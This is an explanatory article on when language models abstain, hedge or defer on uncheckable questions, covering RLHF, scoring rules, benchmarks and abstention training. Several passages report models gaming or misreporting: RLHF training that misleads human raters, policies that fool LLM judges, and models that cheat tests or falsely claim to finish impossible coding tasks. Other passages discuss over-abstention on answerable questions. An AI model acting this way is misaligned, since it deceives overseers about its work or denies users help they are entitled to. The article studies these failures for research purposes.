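# Abstention and deference when AI outputs cannot be checked

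## What it means to decline, hedge or defer on a question nobody can check

Developers turn a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, into an assistant largely by rewarding the responses that people prefer. This works well when people can tell good responses from bad ones, but on many questions they can't, and the training may then reward answers that merely look right. One proposed remedy is to use human approval as a training signal only where someone can verify the result. On the remaining questions, the AI would give no answer (abstention), give an answer and state its doubts (hedging), or pass the question to a person and accept that person's verdict (deference).

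### How approval becomes a training signal

Training a model only to predict text teaches it to write continuations that are plausible but not necessarily true. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) point out that when the model has no answer to draw on, the most likely continuation is still fluent and confident-looking.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the three stages that usually follow. First, developers fine-tune the model on good responses that people have written. Second, they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing responses is much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would like any response, expressed as a single number. Third, they adjust the assistant so that its responses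 score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The modelled probability that a person prefers $y$ to a rival response $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training moves the scores towards the values that make the recorded choices most probable, and the formula has no term for whether a response is true.

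Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's reactions to chatbot responses. Someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa response, and only that choice enters the training data. The data doesn't show whether the person chose it for the correct name, the caveat or the extra length, and someone who knew nothing about South African politics would have produced a data point of the same form.

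In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preferences. A program compares the response with an answer key, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes an answer key as work done in advance that makes it trivial to check any number of proposed solutions. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The most trainable tasks have solutions that everyone agrees on and that a checker can rank by quality and verify in seconds, in bulk and with little noise. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives this as the standard explanation for why the best models can migrate Bun, a large software project, to another programming language in a week, but are progressing more slowly on work that is harder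 to check.

When there is no answer key, developers increasingly use a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for training data-analysis agents, uses a judge for tasks with and without a reference answer. On tasks with one, the judge scores accuracy, completeness and hallucination (invented content). On open-ended research tasks, it scores relevance, analytical depth and logical soundness, but not accuracy. Both sets of scores run from 0 to 3 and feed the same training process.

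### Where approval and truth come apart

*Deep Learning for Physicists* mentions that raters may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow and favour a wrong answer that looks convincing. Liu and colleagues distinguish the true usefulness of a response from the reward model's estimate of it. Optimisation makes matters worse by steering the assistant towards responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds that no rater ever saw, a problem usually called reward hacking. An estimate can therefore be accurate on average and still be a bad target for training.

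*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how standard RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's outputs. Human subjects had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether outputs were correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with an answer key. After RLHF, the rate at which subjects approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, a question-answering test, and by 18.3% on APPS, a set of programming problems. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) summarizes the result as a gain of 9.4 in perceived performance and a drop of 1.8 in true performance. The time limit surely contributed, and people with a whole afternoon would catch more errors. But training needs many judgments, and reward models are used because human ratings are slow and expensive. The researchers could see the gap only because they had an answer key, and without it the run would have looked like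 a success.

Replacing the people with LLM judges does not obviously help. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that, without ground truth, a fabricated but plausible reasoning step looks the same in the text as a valid one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges that reason before they grade. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard and supplied the preferences used to train the smaller judges. Training against judges that did not reason led easily to reward hacking. Training against reasoning judges produced models that the gold standard rated highly, but those models earned their ratings by generating adversarial outputs, which also deceived other judges on a popular benchmark.

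*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. When a model is trained on human approval for these tasks, the errors that remain are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch, so later human review is least effective against them.

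### The proposal

If approval misleads where raters cannot check, the obvious step is to stop training on it there, but the AI must still do something when users ask such questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) contains the closest early statement of the idea that it should hold back. They count an AI as aligned if it recognises what it does not know and chooses actions that work however the uncertainty turns out. Where a question hinges on disagreement between people, the system can choose an action that is reasonable on any of the competing views, or fall back on further human deliberation. For long-term safety, they believe that inaction is usually a safe fallback, because it is equivalent to having no powerful AI. They acknowledge that inaction is not always safe, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must quickly dodge left or right.

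*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) also lists calibrated confidence reports and "shutdown and handoff" among its 29 research directions.

Bowkis and colleagues, by contrast, see two ways forward when direct feedback fails. One is to train on easier tasks and count on the skill to carry over to harder ones. The other is to break the hard task into parts that people can judge. They do not list abstention, although Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both works. This is probably because they want AI agents to help estimate the probability that a new model is safe, and an agent that declines does not help the people who must decide whether to deploy that model. Abstention makes more sense as a policy for questions that neither method can handle yet.

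### Why a question may be uncheckable

A question is uncheckable if the people or programs grading the AI cannot confirm its answer within their budget and in time. This depends on the grader, the budget and the date as much as on the question. A question can be vague and still be checkable. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether an AI has identified one correctly.

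*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens the split between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. The criticism is fair, because "hard to verify" covers quite different obstacles, which call for different behaviour from the AI.

Sometimes a question has an answer, but the grader doesn't know it. Irving and Askell give the example of whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law to decide. A rater with neither has little to go on except the tone of the response. A better-qualified grader solves the problem, so deference is best suited to cases like this.

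In other cases somebody could check, but checking would take too much time or money, or be too dangerous. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* predicts that AI will automate tasks that are expensive to verify much sooner than the other hard ones. This seems right, because making checks less expensive shrinks this group but doesn't help with some of the others. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie Griffin, 2026) describes tasks where the direct test is dangerous. Giving an unproven drug to a patient is very informative but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not measure what doctors care about.

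A forecast that nobody can check today may be fully checkable next year. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. Answers that arrive late can still be used to train a model if someone has kept the questions. Until then, stating a probability is usually more helpful than giving no answer.

On other questions, a checker can confirm only one of the two verdicts. One failing test proves that a program has a bug, but passing tests don't prove that it has none, unless they cover every input or are backed by a formal proof. A grader can therefore catch a false assurance that the code is correct only by finding an input that breaks it, and can rarely confirm a true one. Often the accurate response is only that these tests passed and that how the program behaves on other inputs is unknown.

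Reasonable experts may also dispute what would count as a right answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of drawing conclusions about what a research paper implies. "I don't know" is an odd reply to such a question, since there may be no agreed fact for the model to lack. Describing the disagreement would be more informative.

### Abstention, hedging, deference and safety refusal

In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the early research, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) defined abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query. They treated it as a spectrum with five kinds of expression: a model may state that it cannot assist, refute the query, offer several perspectives without preferring one, answer cautiously with a disclaimer because of a perceived risk, or withhold a concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty. A response that declines to give an answer but then speculates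 about what it might be is partial abstention.

The survey also based the decision whether to answer on three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response align with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores.

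None of the three scores measures whether a grader could check the answer. A model may be confident, correct and harmless on a question its supervisors can't check, and the survey's rule would allow the answer. Under the stricter proposal, the model would have to stay silent or express doubt even on some questions it would get right, which is the proposal's most awkward feature. The justification has to be that the model's confidence is itself a product of training, and that nobody has been able to test that confidence on such questions.

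Narrower terms than the survey's help distinguish the options. Abstention is giving no answer because the system judges itself not reliable enough. Hedging is giving an answer with words or a number that lower its stated confidence. Deference is passing the question to a person and accepting their verdict, for reasons of safety as well as accuracy. Asked whether a contract clause is enforceable, a system could abstain by replying that it cannot tell, hedge by replying "probably, perhaps 70%", or defer by sending the clause to a lawyer and following the lawyer's ruling. Consulting the lawyer but then acting on its own view would be taking advice rather than deferring.

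These categories can overlap when studies measure abstention. *Twin Worlds* (2026) defines abstention as a model explicitly refraining from answering. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a grading model, which is instructed to count "I am not sure" and pointing out a fault in the question as abstentions, but not direct answers that lack sufficient caveats. Under that rule, a heavily hedged answer could count as an abstention. Two studies with different grading instructions could therefore report different abstention rates for identical responses.

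Safety refusal means declining because the answer could do harm, whether or not the system knows the answer. Wen and colleagues count it as abstention, under human values, which was reasonable for a survey of everything that makes models decline. For uncheckable questions, it needs a separate category. A model that will not explain how to make a nerve agent may know the method, and the same model may guess at every obscure date it is asked for. A single refusal rate would make it look cautious. Safety refusals are also easier to grade, because a rater can often tell from the request alone whether one was warranted. Whether "I don't know" was warranted depends on what the model would otherwise have answered and whether that answer would have been right.

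### What the proposal needs

The proposal works only if the AI can recognise which questions it applies to, which requires judging both its own reliability and what its graders can confirm. *Twin Worlds* notes that even large models often fail to abstain appropriately. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that developers published in 2026 for impossible coding tasks, where the right response is to report that the task cannot be done. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. The figures do not show whether the models failed to recognise that the tasks were impossible or recognised it and carried on, and these two failures would need different remedies.

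Recognition is useful only if developers can also train the right response. One method in *Deep Learning for Physicists* is to ask a model the same simple question in several wordings, see whether it reliably answers correctly, and fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" where it does not. This works only if somebody knows the right answer. When nobody can check the answer, a grader can see that a response abstains but not whether it should have.

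The system must also remain useful enough that people keep using it. Irving and Askell concede that inaction may not be optimal, and a patient deciding between two treatments has to choose one whether or not the AI answers. Over-abstention, which means declining questions the system would have answered correctly, harms the user with no benefit. A product also can't drop uncheckable questions as marginal, because they include forecasts, legal judgments and whether a piece of software is sound.

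The AI must not learn to decline for the wrong reasons. Ordinary scoring encourages guessing instead, because, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains, "I don't know" earns zero or less while a guess always has some chance of success. How far a penalty for errors changes this can be calculated. The same paper warns that rewarding refusal too generously can lead to indiscriminate abstention. An answer key exposes both faults. Without one, a grader can neither catch a guess that sounds right nor show that a model that declined had the answer, so a model that had learned to decline laborious tasks would look like one that declined because it was unsure.

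## When declining beats answering

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away $L$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect to score $p-(1-p)L$ by answering. This beats the zero it would get for abstaining only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L},$$

where $t$ is the confidence threshold. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the threshold is 0.75. A model that is 60% sure would then score $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$ on average by answering, so it should abstain. One that is 80% sure would score +0.2 and should answer. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9.

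Small misjudgements near the threshold do little harm. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected loss from wrongly choosing to answer or abstain as $(1+L)\,|p-t|$, where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $p$ is the probability of being right, and $t$ is the threshold above which answering is better. With a penalty of 3, a model that answers when it is 74% sure loses only 0.04 points on average compared with abstaining. A rough probability is therefore good enough for many questions, but one that is off by 20 or 30 percentage points can lead to a large loss.

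The formula also applies only when abstaining scores zero. If abstaining loses $a$ points, because someone has to act with or without an answer, the threshold falls to $(L-a)/(1+L)$. With $L=3$ and $a=1$ it is 0.5, and the model that is 60% sure should answer after all. For the driver whose brakes have failed, doing nothing is as bad as swerving the wrong way, so $a=L$ and the threshold is zero, which means any guess is worth making.

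### Chow's rule and selective prediction

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived it for pattern recognition systems that can either classify an input or reject it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a modern version, with a loss of 1 for an error and $c$ for a rejection. The system should reject when its most probable class has a probability of $1-c$ or less. This is the same threshold in different units. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores $1+L$ less, so $c=1/(1+L)$ and $1-c=L/(1+L)$.

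Chow also showed that an operator can calculate the error rate from how often the system rejects at each threshold. This would be useful for questions that nobody can check, because it needs no answer key. But the calculation requires exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that once the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections.

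Researchers now call this kind of system selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should raise selective accuracy. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give an example from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their small model, trained without a penalty for errors, answered nearly everything and got 11.4% wrong. A version trained with a penalty of 10 got only 2.75% wrong but abstained on 34% of the problems. Selective accuracy rose from 88.6% to 95.8%, while the share of all problems answered correctly fell from 88.6% to about 63%. The cautious version lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided, so it is the better choice only where one error outweighs about three right answers.

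When a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and an error earns 0, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives a system's gain over always abstaining as coverage × (selective accuracy − $t$). A system that is right on less than a share $t$ of the questions it answers would therefore score higher by always abstaining.

Declining the least confident cases does not always improve accuracy on the rest. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases still answered if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Doku tested this on film ratings, training on earlier ratings and predicting later ones. Confidence based on the number of past observations, which is a poor guide when people's tastes have changed, violated the condition as often as random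 abstention did.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so $L=0$ and $t=0$, and the tests encourage guessing. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a model that doesn't know someone's birthday still has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point by naming a date.

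In a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps explain why hallucination persists. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. Their account begins with training on text prediction. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it has barely seen. In a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

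Later training could teach the model to hold back on such facts. However, developers choose data, methods and models partly by their test scores, and holding back lowers a model's score on an accuracy test. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for "I don't know". In WildBench, language models grade replies to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a reply with factual errors could score a 5 or 6.

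Jason Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and wanted models to skip questions on which they were not confident. Many people still quote only the accuracy figure. When Kalai and colleagues ran the test, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but a penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The researchers then told both models that only right answers counted and that they should always guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from its willingness to guess.

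Scoreboards have only partly changed since then. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, created the AA-Omniscience benchmark to penalize guessing. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, where zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, and refusing carries no penalty. A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning writer, reports that accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the company's overall index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%.

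A new model can look better or worse than the old one depending on which score is used. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy is therefore higher, but its net score is slightly lower.

In August 2026, Epoch AI changed its instructions for *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA test, to discourage models from declining. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been declining 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, which made their accuracy hard to compare. Epoch now tells models that there is no penalty for being wrong, and the average rate of declining has fallen from 15% to under 1%. This probably measures what the models know more fairly, but the test can no longer show which of them would otherwise decline.

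### Hidden and stated scoring rules

Human exams commonly penalize wrong answers, and students know the penalties in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose giving models the same information by stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Instead of stating a penalty, their prompts offer $t$ points for abstaining, which makes the same choices optimal.

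They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered both alone and with a simple aid against hallucination, in which it wrote two independent answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. In each cell of the table, the first number is the model's average score alone and the second is its average score with the aid. All scores use the penalty scale, on which abstaining earns zero.

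| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule hidden, the aid lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the aid, even though it cut Gemini's error rate (the difference between the first two columns) from about 28% to 9%. Gemini's coverage fell from 99% to 70%, and its selective accuracy rose from about 72% to 87%.

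With the rule stated, the aid raised every score, including Gemini's accuracy, which went from 0.71 to 0.73. That accuracy gain came from a second attempt rather than from declining, because when there was no penalty, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain. The columns with a penalty of 1 do test abstention, and there the aid helped all four models whether or not they knew the rule. The penalty is therefore what makes abstaining worthwhile, and stating it means a cautious method no longer has to score lower on accuracy.

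At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models working alone scored below zero, so a system that always abstained would have beaten them. This means each was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one. The prompt stated the threshold each time, and the models generally abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and warn against using it to compare the models, since they used default settings and did not adjust for cost. They accept that hidden rules are closer to ordinary use, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A test with hidden rules and suitable penalties could also measure whether a model can tell how serious an error would be. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining provides no category for "I would guess...", which is often the most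 useful reply when an answer cannot be checked.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In other experiments, stating the rule had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 99%. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Wang and colleagues also found almost no response to penalties of up to 100. They then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, this improved every model's score at high penalties, but all the scores remained below zero because the models were overconfident.

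A rise in abstention can also have little to do with the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models at a threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the number. Larger models may do better, as those in the *Nature* experiment did, but an abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model responded to the threshold or the wording.

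Confidence can still influence whether a model declines. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models it examined. But models mostly fail to adjust to the stakes when a prompt states them, which is one reason some developers build the rule for when to decline into training rewards instead.

### What the rule presupposes

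The rule requires a usable probability of being right, an agreed penalty for error and a way to check the answer afterwards. A scoring rule can't supply the probability because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes, it gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of success. The usual fix is to correct the model's raw confidence against an answer key, but such corrections transfer poorly to other questions. When Moon corrected confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set, the result was worse than always abstaining, although the reverse transfer did no such harm. Legal judgments surely differ more from trivia than one set of trivia questions differs from another.

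How much weight to give an error is no easier to settle. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Artificial Analysis adds that a failed attempt at writing code can still be useful, whereas a made-up fact never is. Errors on uncheckable questions arguably deserve a higher penalty than errors on similar checkable ones, because an error that nobody can detect will go uncorrected.

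How serious these gaps are depends on why nobody can check the answer. Where the grader lacks expertise, as with the malpractice question, specialists could meet all three requirements by grading a sample of the answers and agreeing on how bad a mistake would be. Sampling also works where checking is expensive. Where checking is dangerous, even checking a sample may be too risky. Doctors can agree that a fatal error with an untested drug would be terrible, but a model's confidence may be unreliable for patients even if it has proved reliable for petri dish experiments.

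The outcomes of past forecasts can show how far to trust the model's probabilities, though such records become outdated, as Doku's film ratings illustrate.

Questions are more likely to mislead a grader when a checker can confirm only one verdict, because the grader still gets results, but they are biased. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it says a program has no bugs, and tests catch half of the faulty programs. A grader who treats every program that passes the tests as bug-free will record the model as right 80% of the time. This is above the 0.75 threshold for answering, but with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, each assurance is worth −0.6 on average.

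When experts disagree about what counts as a right answer, all three requirements fail. There is no agreed outcome whose probability $p$ could represent, people who disagree about the answer will probably also disagree about how bad a wrong one would be, and waiting may not resolve the dispute. A developer could make the formula work again by defining "right" as whatever a panel of reviewers would accept, but the model would then decide when to answer by predicting approval.

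## Training a model to say "I don't know" with an answer key

Developers who have an answer key can train a model to decline, in addition to telling it the scoring rule. Developers already ask for something like this in their published rules. In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, OpenAI told them to express uncertainty, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That instruction was a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document and one level below "do not lie". In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

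Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants its Claude models to be both exceptionally helpful and honest. It counts calibration as part of honesty, meaning that the model's confidence should match how often it is right (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Anthropic also considers excessive caution as real a risk as harm or dishonesty (quoted by the blogger hugobowne).

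These documents describe goals, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the spec. Users also dislike too many caveats, and OpenAI promoted a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant partly for having fewer unnecessary ones. The rules set no confidence threshold, so training has to determine one, through either the examples developers choose or the rewards they set.

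### Learning from examples

R-Tuning, published in 2024, is the best-known early method. It fine-tunes a model to keep answering the training questions it got right and to reply "I don't know" to the rest.

Researchers differ on what counts as not knowing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) labels a question "I don't know" after a single wrong answer from the original model. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) samples 256 responses to each question and uses that label only if none is correct. Both rules can mislabel questions. The first has a 20% chance of teaching a model to decline a question it gets right 80% of the time, and the second has about a 92% chance of counting a question as known when the model gets it right only 1% of the time.

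An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that this kind of labelling noise makes models abstain or hallucinate too much after fine-tuning. The labels also describe only one version of the model, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. If the developer later improves the model, training it on the old labels will teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it can now answer.

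A small number of fine-tuning examples can change how often a model declines to answer. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which examples most influenced abstention in four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, then replaced the responses in 2.5% of the data with various ways of declining. The models then declined more of the unanswerable questions in a test. Rewriting responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect, while deleting the examples or doubling their weight made little consistent difference. A small batch of badly labelled examples could presumably do a lot of harm.

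Labelling a whole response as known or unknown works for short factual questions, but a long response is usually partly right. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to abstain from parts of a response. They split a model's own responses into single statements or reasoning steps and use ground truth to find the wrong ones. They delete the wrong parts or replace them with "Unsure from Here", then fine-tune the model on the result. Deletion makes sense in a biography, where a wrong birthplace doesn't affect the rest. In a mathematical argument, later steps may depend on the mistake, so stopping is usually better.

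HALT has an adjustable threshold that sets how much completeness to give up for correctness. At the strictest setting, it raised the share of correct fragments from 51% to 87% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model across biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine, while the responses kept 53% of the completeness that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. That trade would be worth making for a summary of drug interactions but not for brainstorming. HALT also needs a far more detailed answer key than R-Tuning does, because somebody has to know whether each statement is right.

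### Learning from rewards

With reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which questions the model should decline. *TruthRL* gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

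Suppose that two of eight responses are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is $(2-4)/8=-0.25$, so "I don't know", with a reward of 0, scores above average and becomes more likely. With five right and one wrong, the average would be 0.5 and "I don't know" would become less likely. The model doesn't need to output a confidence estimate, because the success rate of its attempts serves as one.

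The credit for abstaining determines the confidence threshold. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for an abstention, answering is worth $2p-1$ on average at a probability $p$ of being right, so the model should abstain when

$$p<\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

TruthRL's credit of 0 sets the threshold at 0.5. A credit of −0.25 lowers it to 0.375, and a credit of 0.3 raises it to 0.65.

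Jha and colleagues tested several credits on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Credit for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
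|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row fits the theory well. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a credit of −0.5 even a model with no knowledge loses nothing by guessing. Neither model declined any questions at that credit. Abstention rose with the credit in both models, but much faster in Granite, which eventually declined every question.

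Jha and colleagues conclude that credits between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. This seems generous, since with a credit of 0.3, Qwen got 48.0% right, compared with 65.4% before training, when it could also choose "I don't know". With a credit of 0, training appears to have lowered even the model's average reward, from 0.381 (65.4% right minus 27.3% wrong) to 0.287. The test had only about 100 questions, so chance may explain some of the gap.

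Rewards can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally. On open-ended competition mathematics, the untrained Granite model answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems. Training with a credit of −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never declined. To make the model abstain sometimes, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned a version on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.5, this version answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 39%.

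Choosing the "I don't know" labels by the R-Tuning method gave worse results than choosing them at random, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too many of these labels, since it declined about 60% of questions after fine-tuning, compared with about 30% for the random version. The random version also compares badly with the model that never declined, since its share of right answers was 31 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers only 8 points lower.

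### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the score for abstaining at zero and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. Stating the penalty in the prompt had made little difference to frontier models, even when it was 100, so they built it into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried it on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong when trained without a penalty and fewer than 2% wrong when trained with a penalty of 1. With that penalty, it declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

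With a penalty of 10, the model went through a phase of declining nearly everything, including 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps. By step 300, it declined only 10% of the easy puzzles but still more than 95% of the hard ones. It had apparently learned first that declining was safe and then which puzzles it could solve. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle and never recovered.

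On the MATH problems, most of the reduction in wrong answers came with little loss of right ones. A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and only 1 percentage point of right ones. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but also about 25 points of right ones, or roughly seven right answers lost for each error avoided.

An abstention can also trigger another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and gave it the same puzzle again each time it declined, which raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of its abstentions therefore reflected an unlucky attempt rather than a puzzle beyond its ability.

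A more serious limitation is that each model has its penalty built in. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require two models. They also trained a single model on a range of penalties stated in the prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose and did not match the separate models. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds and had similar trouble. The model did not consistently follow thresholds that were not used in training, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining.

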